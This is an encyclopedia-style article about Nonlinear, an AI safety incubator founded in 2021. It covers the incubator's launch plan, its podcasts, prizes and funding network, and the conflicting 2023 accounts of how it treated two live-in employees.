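# Nonlinear: from the 2021 launch of an AI safety incubator to the 2023 dispute over its treatment of employees

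## The 2021 launch plan: finding AI safety projects and paying others to run them

Nonlinear, formally The Nonlinear Fund, is a small organisation that Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz founded in 2021 to find, fund and start projects in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. Many people first heard of it through accusations that Ben Pace published in September 2023 about how the founders had treated two people who lived and worked with them in 2022. Pace works at Lightcone, the organisation that runs the discussion site LessWrong. Nonlinear answered with a long rebuttal in December 2023.

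This took place in and around effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or time and was a main source of early funding for AI safety. The movement does much of its business in public. Organisations announce themselves on the EA Forum, where readers vote on posts and question the people behind them. LessWrong is a similar site with an overlapping readership.

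### More money than projects

In 2021 many people in effective altruism thought the movement had more money than its members knew how to spend. In July, four months after Nonlinear's launch, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), which estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion. Some $22.5 billion of that was the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and $16.5 billion belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. The movement had about 7,400 active members, and donors were giving away only about $420 million a year, roughly 1% of the total.

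The article called the gap a "funding overhang" and illustrated it with a calculation. It assumed that donors could spend 2% of their capital each year without running it down, and wanted to employ 30% of the movement's members at $100,000 each. In 2015, with $10 billion and 2,500 members, they would have had $200 million a year to spend and $75 million in wages to pay, leaving $125 million. In 2021, with $50 billion and 7,500 members, they would have had $1 billion a year to spend and $225 million in wages to pay, leaving $775 million.

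The article described these inputs as "semi-made-up". In *The growth of effective altruism*, an 80,000 Hours talk later that year, the speaker acknowledged that the funding estimates could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. More than a third of the money depended on the value of FTX, which collapsed in 2022. The figures are therefore better evidence of what people believed when Nonlinear started than of what donors had available to give.

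They also cover every cause at once. 80,000 Hours placed the overhang mainly in longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-run future and includes AI safety, and saw much less sign of it in global health. According to a footnote, AI safety was slow to absorb money because, unlike biosecurity, it had no conventional professional field that could take grants. On this account, the movement lacked people to think up large projects, people to run them, and people to judge the applications.

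### The founders

Kat Spartz's *Introducing The Nonlinear Fund* (2021) launched Nonlinear on the EA Forum on 18 March 2021 and introduced both founders. Woods now posts as Kat Spartz, and some older documents call her Katherine Savoie.

Woods had worked in global health. She and Joey Savoie had founded Charity Science, which at first raised money for charities that evaluators rated highly. It raised almost $400,000, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's *How Did It All Start?* (2021), before the team concluded that founding a new charity might do more good than fundraising for existing ones. Five of them spent six months researching which charity to found, and called the project Charity Entrepreneurship. It led to Charity Science Health, which texted parents in India when their children's vaccinations were due.

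Accounts of Woods's role in Charity Entrepreneurship differ a little. The launch post lists it, by then an incubator for new charities, among the organisations she co-founded. According to Charity Entrepreneurship's own history, she was part of the original research project, but Savoie launched the full organisation with Karolina Sarek while Woods continued to lead Charity Science Health, the vaccination charity. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2019) said that Savoie and Woods had both left Charity Science Health's operations to focus on Charity Entrepreneurship. The disagreement is probably only about whether Charity Entrepreneurship's founding dates from the research project or from the full organisation.

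The vaccination charity had a mixed record. Open Philanthropy recorded that it received $200,000 for its first year and $357,543 for its second through GiveWell's programme for promising young charities. GiveWell ended its support in May 2019. It estimated that the charity's programme was about seven times as cost-effective as handing out cash, somewhat below the charities it was then funding, and it could not draw broad conclusions about whether text reminders work. It also saw no "standout operational success", though it recommended a parting grant of $214,425. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Charities* credits it with sending reminders to 250,000 caregivers in seven Indian states and dates its merger with another charity, Suvita, to April 2020. The launch post described a charity that "increases vaccination rates in India", a more confident claim than GiveWell, its main evaluator, had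 made.

Spartz came from viral media. He started MuggleNet, a Harry Potter fan site, at twelve. When the journalism institute Poynter (2016) interviewed him, he ran Dose, a company of about 50 people whose two main sites drew more than 50 million visitors a month. Tribune Media had just invested nearly $25 million in Dose. The company mostly spread stories that other people had made. Its software generated dozens of headlines for a story, measured which worked best, and used the traffic data to correct editors' wrong choices. Spartz worked part time at Nonlinear while also investing in start-ups.

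Neither founder had worked in AI safety, but both were used to producing many candidates and choosing among them by score. The plan for Nonlinear began the same way.

### Choosing the ideas

Analysts would first list as many possible projects as they could in a spreadsheet, one per row. They would then choose criteria for the columns, such as cost-effectiveness or indirect effects, and research each idea against each criterion. Next, they would try to "destroy" the ideas by looking for any fact or argument that ruled them out. Finally, they would compare the remaining ideas and work out how to get them done.

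The launch post acknowledges that the process resembles the one Charity Entrepreneurship used. A member of the team that chose the vaccination charity had described it in *Using a Spreadsheet to Make Good Decisions*. The team started with 30 health and poverty programmes and spent one month of the six-month project on the criteria alone. It gave the most weight to cost-effectiveness, flexibility and scalability, moderate weight to strength of evidence, and little to logistics. The team cut the list to eight through shallow research, then to five through deeper research and conversations with experts. Text-message reminders ranked first. The team wished it had talked to the experts sooner, since the experts could quickly dismiss weak options.

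Charity Entrepreneurship later made the method more formal. In its *Weighted Factor Model*, researchers multiply each idea's score on each criterion by that criterion's weight and combine the results. If they use raw scores, and scores on one criterion range widely while every idea gets a four or a five on another, the first criterion will dominate the ranking whatever weights the researchers intended. Converting each score x to a z-score, (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores on that criterion, prevents this by giving every criterion the same spread.

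The model also limits how far any one factor can move the result. In an ordinary cost-effectiveness calculation, a single enormous number, such as the count of beings a project might affect, can outweigh all the others. This limit is useful in AI safety, where people often argue from the size of the whole future. Charity Entrepreneurship expected the model to work best where many factors matter and hard data are scarce. Both are true of AI safety. The organisation also warned that the model can make judgements look like measurements, and gave it only a quarter to a half of the weight in its final decisions, which also drew on three other methods.

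It was unclear how well the method would carry over to AI safety. Its first large test led to the choice of a charity that GiveWell later dropped. The same research also identified food fortification, which led to Fortify Health, a charity that was doing well in 2021 by Charity Entrepreneurship's account. In global health, an outsider could later estimate the good done per dollar, but AI safety had no comparable check. Brian Tan suggested in a comment on the launch post that it might take two years or longer to learn whether a piece of technical research had helped. Another commenter, MichaelA, asked how Nonlinear's process would differ from Charity Entrepreneurship's. Woods did not reply to either of them on these points.

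Nonlinear would put each idea to a board of advisers before acting on it, to spot ways it could do harm. The five advisers named in the launch post were Jonas Vollmer, Spencer Greenberg, Alex Zhu, David Moss and Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Woods wanted to add people from all the major safety organisations and schools of thought.

### Paying someone to carry them out

The post lists grants, advocacy, requests for proposals, and incubation as ways to turn a chosen idea into a project. Incubation means finding a founder for the idea and providing mentoring and initial funding. Woods had seen this work on a small scale with Fortify Health, which began with a $30,000 grant from the vaccination charity and an hour of mentoring a week. But Nonlinear expected to rely mainly on grants and requests for proposals, and the post explains requests for proposals in the most detail.

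With an ordinary grant, someone who already has a project applies for money and the funder decides whether to provide it. Woods asks the reader to imagine a programme officer at a large foundation who has plenty of money and a good idea for making AI safer, but finds that nobody is working on it, or that the only team doing so is not very good. The officer is too useful in their current job to leave and run the project, and persuading an existing organisation to take it up is awkward, so ordinary grants alone would not get the idea carried out.

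In a request for proposals (RFP), a funder publishes a description of what it wants done and offers to pay whoever can do it. In the post's example, Nonlinear announces that it will give up to $200,000 to the right team or teams for a particular idea. The goal can be as broad as reducing malaria in Uganda or as narrow as handing out 10,000 bednets in one district. Applicants send a plan, a budget and some evidence that they are competent. The funder interviews the strongest applicants, picks one, and then checks in between once a month and once a year. Woods argued that this takes much less management than doing the work in-house, and that even the announcement helps, because people learn from it that money and interest exist.

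Much of the plan depends on the post's prediction that "then people will come." An RFP is a sensible response to a shortage of ideas, but it does much less about a shortage of people able to run projects, which 80,000 Hours considered just as serious. A funder can advertise $200,000 and still hear only from weak teams. MichaelA pointed out that the Long-Term Future Fund, an existing EA grantmaker, had also shown interest in seeking out projects instead of waiting for applications. The post set no date for a first RFP or grant round.

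### What readers asked

In the most popular comment, Tan observed that neither founder seemed to have a background in technical AI safety research and asked why they expected to be able to judge projects in the field. His comment has 85 points, more than the post's 71. Woods replied that Nonlinear did not intend to do technical work and would concentrate on non-technical projects "for the time being". She said she was studying machine learning so that she could talk to specialists, but was very far from being able to contribute to the field. She added that Nonlinear was preparing a second advisory board of machine-learning experts.

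Tan was still unsure what a non-technical AI safety project would be, so Woods gave an example: an agency that would hire personal assistants and pair them with leading safety researchers. She reasoned that if the field was short of talent, one remedy was to make the people already in it more productive. The example partly answers the objection, because judging a recruitment agency takes little knowledge of machine learning. It does require some knowledge of which researchers are worth helping, though, and for that Nonlinear would depend on outsiders. Woods seems to have accepted this. When another reader, jackmalde, suggested that Nonlinear take its ideas from established research organisations and do the "grunt work" itself, she replied that this was already part of the plan, and that one of her first steps would be to ask those organisations what they wanted done.

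MichaelA was more worried about side effects. A newcomer who looked naive or slapdash could damage the reputation of other people working on the same problems. Woods wrote that she lost sleep over the possibility of doing harm, and described a project she had dropped the year before because some experts had misgivings. Their reasons had not convinced her, but they knew the area better than she did. Deferring to advisers in this way was cautious and gave them considerable power over what Nonlinear would do, but nothing in the post or in her replies obliged the founders to follow advice they disagreed with.

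Woods said that Nonlinear had "a donor who is funding everything", but did not name the donor. She hoped to raise money later, both for particular ideas and for the organisation as a whole. By December 2023, according to the EA Forum's *Nonlinear* topic page, Nonlinear had received nearly $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $250,000 from the Future Fund, FTX's grantmaking arm. In 2021, a reader called andyljones had asked what Nonlinear could do better than the Survival and Flourishing Fund or the Long-Term Future Fund, but nobody answered the question, which got 40 points.

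Woods was in no hurry to hire permanent researchers and wanted outside criticism of the strategy first. The post still advertised jobs and internships, with applications due by 2 April. Nonlinear was looking for research analysts, someone to handle social media, a video editor for Miles, and technical help with projects such as an automatic EA podcast, which became one of the first things it built. It also wanted an executive assistant for the founders, who could work remotely or travel with Woods. Woods had no fixed home and was dividing the year between the Caribbean and Europe.

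## What Nonlinear built: podcasts, incubated projects, prizes and a funding network

On 19 October 2021 Nonlinear released the Nonlinear Library, an automatic podcast that it had sought technical help with when the organisation launched. The podcast uses text-to-speech software to read out posts from the EA Forum, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a smaller site for technical research on AI safety.

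### The Nonlinear Library

A program selected posts with enough karma, a score based on readers' votes, and turned them into episodes. The threshold was 25 on the EA Forum and 30 on LessWrong, while the Alignment Forum had so few posts that it needed none. A reader recognised the voice as "Matthew" from Amazon's Polly service, which Woods confirmed, and remarked that the code producing it was two lines long. Nonlinear's own work was mostly fixing formatting errors and mispronunciations and delivering the audio through ordinary podcast apps, where people could queue up posts for a commute.

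An automated episode cost about $1, compared with at least $30 for one read by a hired reader. Nonlinear thought that human readers might manage seven articles a week, too few to keep up with new posts. Automation also suited its search for "passive impact", a term modeled on passive income, through projects that would run with little upkeep once set up.

Nonlinear wanted more people to take in existing research, and it illustrated the benefit with invented numbers. In its example, a researcher spends 100 hours on a report that does $1,000 of good for each relevant person who reads it. The report gets 500 views and 100 people finish it, so it does $100,000 of good, or $1,000 per hour of work. If another 100 people listen to it while commuting, that adds $100,000 of good at almost no cost.

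This assumes that the listeners would not have read the post anyway, and that they get as much from it as readers do. Some people certainly listened to posts they would not have read. One commenter played six posts at five in the morning while walking a baby to sleep, and another estimated that the Library added 10 to 20 hours of content a week. But both were enthusiasts, and their comments don't show whether anyone made better decisions as a result.

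Nonlinear did not ask for permission, but authors could fill in a form to exclude one article or all their work. Woods argued that more than 99.9% of authors would be thrilled, that fewer than 0.01% would not, and that asking everyone was not feasible. One objector pointed out that the EA Forum did not have 10,000 authors, so a single objection already put the figure above 0.01%. Another reader suggested that the software could message each author and convert the post only if the author agreed.

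Nonlinear then added a separate feed for each forum and playlists of about 400 of the most popular posts from each. An author who had filled in the opt-out form found their posts on Spotify anyway. Woods apologised and had them removed. She explained that the automatic filter covered the main feed but not the one-off playlists, and said Nonlinear would add a check to its procedure for new channels. In October 2022 the EA Forum announced a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse posts, so the legal objection probably mattered much less for new posts there.

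In December 2022, the EA Forum team introduced its own official podcast in *Announcing* and hoped to work with Nonlinear on better AI narration. On 30 May 2023, peterhartree, Walker and colleagues (2023) began a trial of AI narration for every new EA Forum post with the company TYPE III AUDIO, as described in *Announcement*.

The Nonlinear Library announced its closure on 26 September 2024. Nonlinear reasoned that because both forums now had official channels, further episodes would have no "counterfactual impact", meaning that things would turn out the same without them. The podcast app Castbox lists 4,976 episodes of The Nonlinear Fund's *The Nonlinear Library*, but a listener had earlier counted 5,791 on another podcast index, so the true total may be higher. At $1 each, the episodes would have cost roughly $5,000 to $6,000, not counting staff time.

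### Incubation and the hiring agency

Nonlinear also offered to turn ideas into new charities. On a donation site, it said it aimed to increase the number of talented people in longtermist work tenfold by launching "dozens of high impact charities". It estimated that around 100 people were working to make AI safe, so a founder who hired 100 newcomers would double the field.

The page lists the Library, a hiring agency and EA Houses as results. The Library is a weak example of finding an outside founder because Nonlinear built it.

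The hiring agency grew out of an example Woods had given in 2021, a service to find personal assistants for safety researchers. Open Philanthropy recommended $15,000 for the agency, though it expected it to serve members of the EA community in general. According to the EA Forum topic page, Woods published a post titled "EA needs a hiring agency and Nonlinear will fund you to start one" on 17 January 2022. Nonlinear's donation page describes a service that helps EA organisations hire at scale, but does not include the number of people hired.

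EA Houses followed on 15 April 2022, matching people who had spare rooms with people who needed somewhere to stay. The announcement was one of Nonlinear's most popular, with 223 points on the EA Forum, compared with 187 for the Library and 71 for the original launch. Like the hiring agency, EA Houses served the whole movement, so any benefit to AI safety was indirect.

In 2022, the founders quarrelled with Alice, one of the two former employees at the centre of the later dispute, over who controlled a project she was incubating.

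### Superlinear and the Truman Prize

In November 2021, Emerson Spartz offered $1,000 to anyone who could think of a good bounty for reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In 2022 Nonlinear built Superlinear, a platform where visitors could enter prize competitions, propose new prizes, or add money to existing ones. One prize, which had no deadline, paid for essays of at least 1,000 words on the "most important century", a series of blog posts about the long-run importance of this century.

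Nonlinear announced a $500,000 prize fund to go with the platform. It planned to give up to $50,000 each to ten or more "regrantors", who would think up prizes and pay for them out of their share. Nonlinear reasoned that only hundreds of people worked for EA organisations, while thousands of others followed the movement and might contribute if offered a reward for a specific task.

The most elaborate prize was the Truman Prize, which Nonlinear announced on 22 September 2022 with a pool of $100,000 and awards of $5,000 to $10,000 each. David Manheim, a researcher in the movement, came up with the idea. The prize rewarded people who had given up public credit because their work would do more good that way. It was named after a remark attributed to President Harry Truman about how much people can accomplish if they don't care who gets the credit.

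In Nonlinear's example, Sam makes a breakthrough and lets a politician present it as their own, because more people will then accept it. Anyone who knows what happened, including the politician, can nominate Sam. Superlinear screens the nomination and sends it to whichever of the prize's eight judges is best placed to find someone who can confirm the story. That judge picks two other people, who need not be judges. The three check the claim, decide on the award, and choose how much to reveal. If they approve the award, Superlinear pays Sam.

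The names of the three people who sign an award are always public, but the winner's name and work may stay secret, sometimes for five years or more. This secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the evidence would often undo the sacrifice that earned the prize. But outsiders cannot check a secret award and have to trust the three signers.

Readers argued mostly about the name. One thought it improper to use Truman's name without his family's consent. Manheim looked into it and found no estate that could give permission. Drew Spartz, who worked on Superlinear, said Nonlinear would change the name if a descendant complained.

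The announced sums show only what Nonlinear offered. It is unclear how many prizes Superlinear paid, or how much of the $500,000 reached winners.

### Emergency grants after FTX

FTX collapsed less than two months after the Truman Prize opened. Fortune (2022) reported that the board of FTX's Future Fund had resigned together and expected the fund to be unable to honour many of its grants. Some people had already planned their work or rent around that money.

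On 13 November 2022 Nonlinear offered these grantees bridge funding of less than $10,000 each. It modelled the scheme on Fast Grants, which had quickly funded Covid research, and the application took under ten minutes. Commenters worried about clawbacks, in which a bankruptcy court makes recipients return money. Nonlinear replied that the grants would come from its own budget, its team's personal money and other donors, not from FTX.

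Minh, an intern who worked on the scheme, later wrote that about 40 people had applied and that Nonlinear had approved about ten of the most urgent requests. About eight applicants needed an answer within a week. By then much of the discussion under the announcement was about an anonymous commenter's accusation that Nonlinear had mistreated employees and interns, which Nonlinear had disputed.

The blogger Scott Alexander put Nonlinear in touch with a few dozen other donors. With the applicants' consent, Nonlinear shared their applications in a database that about 30 donors could read. Some donors chose which applications to fund, while others, including Alexander, preferred to leave the decision to Nonlinear. Nonlinear (2023) reported that the group had given out roughly $500,000 in all. Ten grants of under $10,000 add up to less than $100,000, so most of the money must have gone out in later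 grants or in larger ones by other donors.

Nonlinear estimated that sharing the applications had "possibly" led to four times as many people getting money and ten times as much in donations, but it did not show how it reached these figures. The experience led it to try sharing applications again in 2023, in an experiment open to any project relevant to AI safety. Nonlinear has since closed the emergency fund and now directs applicants to Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and other funders.

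### The Nonlinear Network

Nonlinear opened the Nonlinear Network on 12 April 2023. Applicants submitted one application, which could be a copy of one written for another funder, and could ask for a few thousand dollars to a few million. Nonlinear gave funders access to a database of applications that matched their interests, such as forecasting or research into the inner workings of AI models. Funders could contact applicants directly or ask Nonlinear to coordinate. The Network started with about 30 funders and grew to about 50.

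Nonlinear argued that the funding network was needed because donors and applicants could not find each other. It had talked to dozens of people who were "earning to give", or taking well-paid jobs in order to donate. Many wanted to support AI safety but did not know where to look for projects. Applicants often knew of only one or two funders and gave up after a rejection. The 2021 plan had instead assumed that money was available but someone needed to think up projects to fund.

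One reader asked how the Network would keep harmful projects from getting money. The Long-Term Future Fund might spot and reject them, but some individual donors would not. This is an instance of the unilateralist's curse, in which any one of many people can make something happen alone, so the most optimistic of them decides. If each of 50 funders independently had a 2% chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project, the chance that at least one would back it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The true effect would be smaller, because donors think somewhat alike and do not all read every application.

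Woods replied that these donors were already giving money away, that people on the EA Forum would harshly criticize a bad idea, and that established funders also made mistakes. The first two points are not very reassuring, because the donors might otherwise have given to something safer, and public criticism helps only if it comes before the harm.

Woods had a better argument about good projects, which compared funding AI safety to investing in start-ups. Even Y Combinator, perhaps the best judge of start-ups, loses money on most of its investments, and it at least eventually learns which companies made money. Big EA funders often have just one person read an application, and that person may be tired or know little about the field. With more judges, fewer good projects should go unfunded. But if it is that hard to tell whether a project will help, it must also be hard to tell whether it will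 do harm, and a harmful project gets just as many extra chances at funding.

A reader called vin raised two practical problems. Sending everything to everyone might use up more of the grantmakers' scarce time, and each funder might hold back, expecting another to pay.

Others objected to Nonlinear acting as the intermediary between applicants and donors. One reader did not trust Nonlinear in that role because of the accusations about how it treated staff. Another wanted an open-source tool that gave Nonlinear no way to influence who could apply to whom. Nonlinear answered that it made no funding decisions and only helped applicants and donors find each other. That was a fair description of the Network's design, but Nonlinear still ran the database and matched applications to donors. During the emergency round, some donors had also let Nonlinear make their funding decisions for them.

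The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, summarised a talk by Woods and called the Network's first round successful, but gave no figures for applications, grants or dollars. Woods planned later rounds with matching funds and quadratic funding. In quadratic funding, a shared pool tops up donations so that a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project with 100 donations of $1 would get $10,000, while a project with one donation of $100 would get $100, so the method favours projects with many supporters.

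### Who paid for Nonlinear

Most of Nonlinear's known outside funding came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In the first half of 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) announced a $599,000 grant from him for Nonlinear's general support, the third-largest sum in the round. The money was to go through Nonlinear's fiscal sponsor, Rethink Charity, an established charity that accepted donations on its behalf. The fund's process favours projects that at least one adviser is excited about, so the grant does not show that the advisers as a group rated Nonlinear highly.

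The Survival and Flourishing Fund published this figure as a recommendation. According to the EA Forum's topic page, Nonlinear received the money, but the page cites only the fund's announcement. Nonlinear said in November 2022 that it had received money from the fund, but didn't give an amount.

It is unclear how much of the Future Fund's $250,000, which one commenter dated to April 2022, Nonlinear received. Nonlinear said that it had received Future Fund money too and was undecided about "the ethics and legalities" of spending it, which suggests that at least some of the grant had arrived. But Minh wrote that Nonlinear had "lost $250k in funding", which could mean that the grant never came or that Nonlinear could no longer rely on it. Open Philanthropy's $15,000 is also on record only as a recommendation.

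The three awards add up to $864,000. Nonlinear also had private donors, and said that Emerson Spartz gave it a six-figure sum every year.

### What became of the 2021 plan

Nonlinear incubated projects and made grants, as it had said it would. Its offer to fund a hiring agency resembled a request for proposals, since Nonlinear had chosen the project and was looking for someone to run it. Prizes instead paid people for work they had already done. The Network moved furthest from the plan because it let dozens of donors choose the projects.

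The announcements showed little evidence of the research stage Nonlinear had planned in 2021, which was to score ideas in a spreadsheet and then look for objections that would rule them out. Nonlinear instead justified the Library with a hypothetical calculation. When it launched the Network, it wrote that it knew of "many valid critiques" but was keeping the post short "so we actually ship it". It explained why it had started each new project, but not why it had moved away from its original method.

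A reader later asked whether the AI safety fund launched in 2021 had made any grants or started any organisations. Nonlinear replied that it was putting together a fuller list of what it had funded and incubated, and that it had dropped the word "Fund" from its name.

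## The 2022 working arrangement and the conflicting accounts of it

Most public information about how the two former employees, Alice and Chloe, lived and worked with the founders comes from Pace's September 2023 post, *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, and Nonlinear's December reply. The reply, which has an appendix of about 200 pages, disputes most of his account.

Chloe gave her own account in a comment under Pace's post, and warned that her stories were hard to back up with written evidence. Ozy Brennan, a blogger in the movement, read the whole appendix for *Practically-a-Book Review* and checked it against what Pace had written. Brennan knew of no public statement by Alice, so her side is known mostly from Pace and from messages that Nonlinear published.

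### What both sides accept

Woods, Emerson Spartz and his brother Drew lived together and moved between rented houses once or twice a month. They stayed in Puerto Rico, St Martin and the Bahamas, among other places. Alice joined them in November 2021, after a long conversation with Emerson at an EA conference and a video call with Woods. She kept her previous job at first, began working with Nonlinear around February 2022, and left in June. Chloe answered a job advertisement and started in January 2022. She left in July according to Pace, or in June according to Nonlinear.

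Chloe handled operations for the organisation and was also the founders' personal assistant. Alice's position was less clear, even to the founders. Pace found that Woods had thought of her as an employee since the end of February, while Emerson had thought of her mainly as someone travelling and collaborating with them by choice. Emerson considered her stipend a generous gift.

### The compensation package

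The package was $1,000 a month in cash, plus housing, food and travel. Nonlinear valued it at about $70,000 a year, with $12,000 in cash and about $58,000 in benefits. The employee could spend only the cash, 17% of the total, as she liked. Pace's post gave the total as $75,000, with a footnote saying that Woods had later corrected it to $70,000.

Chloe did not regard this as a $70,000 salary, because she had little say over most of it. Pace reported that she and Alice had to ask permission for personal purchases. Chloe recalled Emerson telling her that her January salary was higher because he had bought her a laptop, though nobody had told her that the laptop counted as pay. When she resigned, she told Woods that she wanted a salary so that she could choose her own housing, meals and travel. Woods asked for a figure, and Chloe repeated the $75,000 she had heard Woods use. Woods took this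 to mean $75,000 on top of her expenses, but Chloe says she meant it to replace the package.

Nonlinear says Chloe got what she had agreed to. It has a written contract and recordings of her job interviews, and it believes she was able to save her entire stipend. It also says that when Alice asked for cash instead, it agreed and let her choose her own pay, which she set at a rate of $72,000 a year.

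The contract is good evidence that Nonlinear put the stipend and the paid expenses in writing. It is weaker evidence of what Chloe understood when she took the job because, according to a commenter who had read the appendix, Nonlinear sent the contract six days after she started. The interview recordings are better evidence of what she understood. Nonlinear also says that the $70,000 was only an estimate and that it never planned to make the benefits "add up" to that amount.

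Pace believed nobody had kept accounts to check the benefits against the promised figure. Nonlinear later published a list of its spending, and Brennan found that it had been on course to spend $70,000 to $75,000 a year on each woman. But Nonlinear seemed to have drawn up the list only after the women complained about pay, and the columns do not add up. For Alice, the items, the subtotals and the stated total give three different sums, and the list includes rent for her in rooms where she was not staying. About a quarter of the spending on Chloe went on flights, a car, a laptop and a phone, which most employers would treat as costs of the job, and excluding it would reduce $70,000 to about $52,500.

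Without financial accounts from the time, nobody could have told Chloe in early 2022 what her package was worth. This does not prove that Nonlinear broke its contract, which did not guarantee a total value. It was also unclear what the package covered. Alice and Chloe told Pace that they once spent several days driving around Puerto Rico comparing prices for medical care because they did not know whether Nonlinear would pay. Nonlinear described Emerson's payments for Alice's care as personal generosity, but also counted medical costs in its estimate of her compensation.

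### Legal employment

Pace wrote that Nonlinear had never legally employed either woman. Nonlinear replied that it had not yet incorporated, that this was normal for a start-up, and that setting up the legal structure was one of Chloe's first tasks. The contract does not contradict Pace here, because an organisation can write down terms without putting anyone on a legal payroll.

Brennan did not accept the explanation. Nonlinear's job advertisement described the organization as a project of Spartz Philanthropies, which was already incorporated, and Rethink Charity was its fiscal sponsor. Brennan thought either could have employed the women. Pace told Brennan that the real obstacle was a US work visa, and that Nonlinear had expected Chloe to prepare both her own part of the application and the employer's. Brennan did not have time to ask Nonlinear about this, so the claim rests on Pace's account.

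Brennan, who is not a lawyer, also thought the arrangement probably broke tax and minimum-wage laws. One commenter worked out that $1,000 a month came to $5.68 an hour, below the minimum wage in Puerto Rico.

### Late payment and Alice's savings

Alice told Pace that she received no salary for five months, then about $1,000 a month for two months, and about $6,000 after she quit. Nonlinear and Alice disagreed about whether the payments began in February or April. She said she had €700 in the bank when she left, which was not enough to cover that month's bills. Pace added that Alice did not claim Nonlinear had failed to pay her.

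Nonlinear says Alice did make that claim to other people, and it showed Pace messages from people who believed she had received nothing or $500. Pace agreed that they were wrong, since Alice had received about $8,000. Nonlinear also says it consistently paid her on time and has the messages and bank receipts to prove it. But Brennan found that Nonlinear's own screenshots show her April stipend reaching her in mid-June and her May stipend in July. Nonlinear had sent the April payment on time, but it seems to have got stuck in verification. Woods explained the May delay by saying that Alice had "wanted space".

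As for the €700, Nonlinear says Alice had another bank account and a business that brought in about $3,000 a month. It attributes that figure to what Alice told the founders, so it is still unclear how much money she could have drawn on if she had left sooner.

### Living apart and seeing friends and family

Pace wrote that the two women "were not able to live apart from the family unit". Nonlinear called this false, saying that Alice had spent two of her four months as an employee living or working elsewhere, including one month with her family and part of the other in FTX's apartments in the Bahamas. Brennan agreed that Pace's wording was misleading, but thought he had meant that Nonlinear refused to pay for a separate rental. Woods did not deny that it had refused. Renting their own place would have used up most or all of the $1,000 stipend.

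Alice and Chloe also told Pace that the founders advised them not to spend time with "low value people", including their families and locals. Nonlinear answered that Chloe had written a policy encouraging them to invite friends and family, that one of her guests had stayed for two of Chloe's five months with Nonlinear, and that Woods had urged Alice to call her family regularly. These are good answers to a charge that the founders cut the women off from everyone else.

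They do not disprove the charge about advice. According to the appendix, the founders recommended that Alice reschedule a family visit because leading figures in the field were coming to stay. Nonlinear also acknowledges telling her that she might do more good by spending less time with "random bartenders" and more with the people Woods had introduced her to, though it says she had asked how to increase her impact. She visited her family anyway. Brennan suggests that the house was full of visitors, but most of them were effective altruists, and the women may have missed people from outside the movement.

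### Household chores and days off

According to Pace, the employees said they did all the menial work in the house because the founders considered the employees' time less valuable. Chloe wrote that Nonlinear assigned everyone an hourly rate, with Emerson at the top, followed by Woods, Drew, Alice and herself.

Nonlinear replied that chores were part of an assistant's job and that Chloe knew this before she accepted. The interview transcripts support that, though the advertisement did not mention cleaning. Brennan thought Pace should have told his readers that chores were part of her job. Nonlinear also said that assistant work took about 10% of Chloe's time, according to her own time records, and that she had two paid hours a day for professional development. Brennan put the housework at five to ten hours a week, which would be 12% to 25% of a 40-hour week. Chloe's job description does not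 explain why Alice, who was not an assistant, also did chores.

In her comment, Chloe says that work cut into her free time. On a day off in St Martin, she says, Emerson asked her to organise a trip to the nearby island of St Barths. She had less than an hour to check seven people's passports and the Covid rules, book the ferry, and get everyone to the dock. When they arrived, the others sat down for coffee while she called about ten rental companies to find a quad bike for Emerson. Nonlinear describes this as one hour of weekend work on a free trip that Chloe could enjoy too, and says it never happened again after she complained. Chloe remembers that Woods agreed it was wrong but that they never settled on a solution.

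She also said that she packed and repacked the founders' belongings into five suitcases while they worked, and that Emerson shouted when he found he had to pack some things himself. Nonlinear said that packing was her job but that Emerson should not have snapped at her.

### Driving without a licence

Chloe could not drive when Nonlinear hired her. The founders and Drew taught her, and she then drove in Puerto Rico for one or two months without a licence. Pace wrote that she was strongly encouraged to do this and risked going to jail. Nonlinear said that the penalty was a $50 fine, that she was keen to learn, and that it had told her many times she could take Ubers at its expense.

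Brennan thinks Pace was wrong about jail. Chloe agrees that she was excited to learn to drive, but says this was because it was so hard to get anywhere otherwise. She needed three lifts to a city 30 minutes away, and tried to persuade the others by pointing out that a shop there sold Emerson's favourite breakfast cereal. Nonlinear says it was not difficult to get a taxi. A commenter who later tested this got no answer from two companies, and a third quoted $45 for a 40-minute ride.

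Brennan believed that Woods had not meant to pressure Chloe, but thought Chloe had no realistic alternative and blamed Nonlinear for giving a non-driver a job that required driving. Chloe says she had to drive daily, while Woods says it was once a week, for groceries.

### Food during an illness

In December 2021, before she worked for Nonlinear, Alice fell ill in Puerto Rico. She told Pace that nobody in the house would go out to get her vegan food, and that she "barely ate for 2 days" and then gave up being vegan. Nonlinear said it had bought her food, that there was vegan food in the house, and that Woods had offered to cook it. Pace included a shorter version of this denial in his post.

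Brennan reconstructed most of what happened from messages in the appendix. Emerson and Drew declined to go to Burger King for a vegan burger because they wanted to work somewhere nicer. Woods, who was ill herself, went out and bought mashed potatoes. Between dinner on 14 December and dinner on 16 December, Alice seems to have eaten only the potatoes and a light breakfast, although the house also had oatmeal, almonds, tomatoes and an orange. According to the messages, the brothers ordered her a vegan burger on the second evening, but Alice denies receiving one.

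### The incubated project and its $240,000

Alice told Pace that she stayed partly because she expected to run her own organisation, with $100,000 from FTX. In Alice's last month, Woods told her that Nonlinear would keep the money in its own account and that she would have to ask for it. Alice quit and gave Nonlinear full ownership of the project at its request.

Nonlinear says the project was never hers. She managed its Productivity Fund, which had about $240,000, and Nonlinear has documents that call her a project manager. It says it never sent her the money or a grant agreement. It also accuses her of secretly opening a bank account and trying to move the $240,000 there, though it does not think she meant any harm.

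Nonlinear had previously described her role differently. After a call with the founders, Pace wrote a paraphrase of Nonlinear's position and sent it to them before publishing. It referred to "the org she was incubating with us" and said that they had discussed giving her 95% control and that she wanted all of it.

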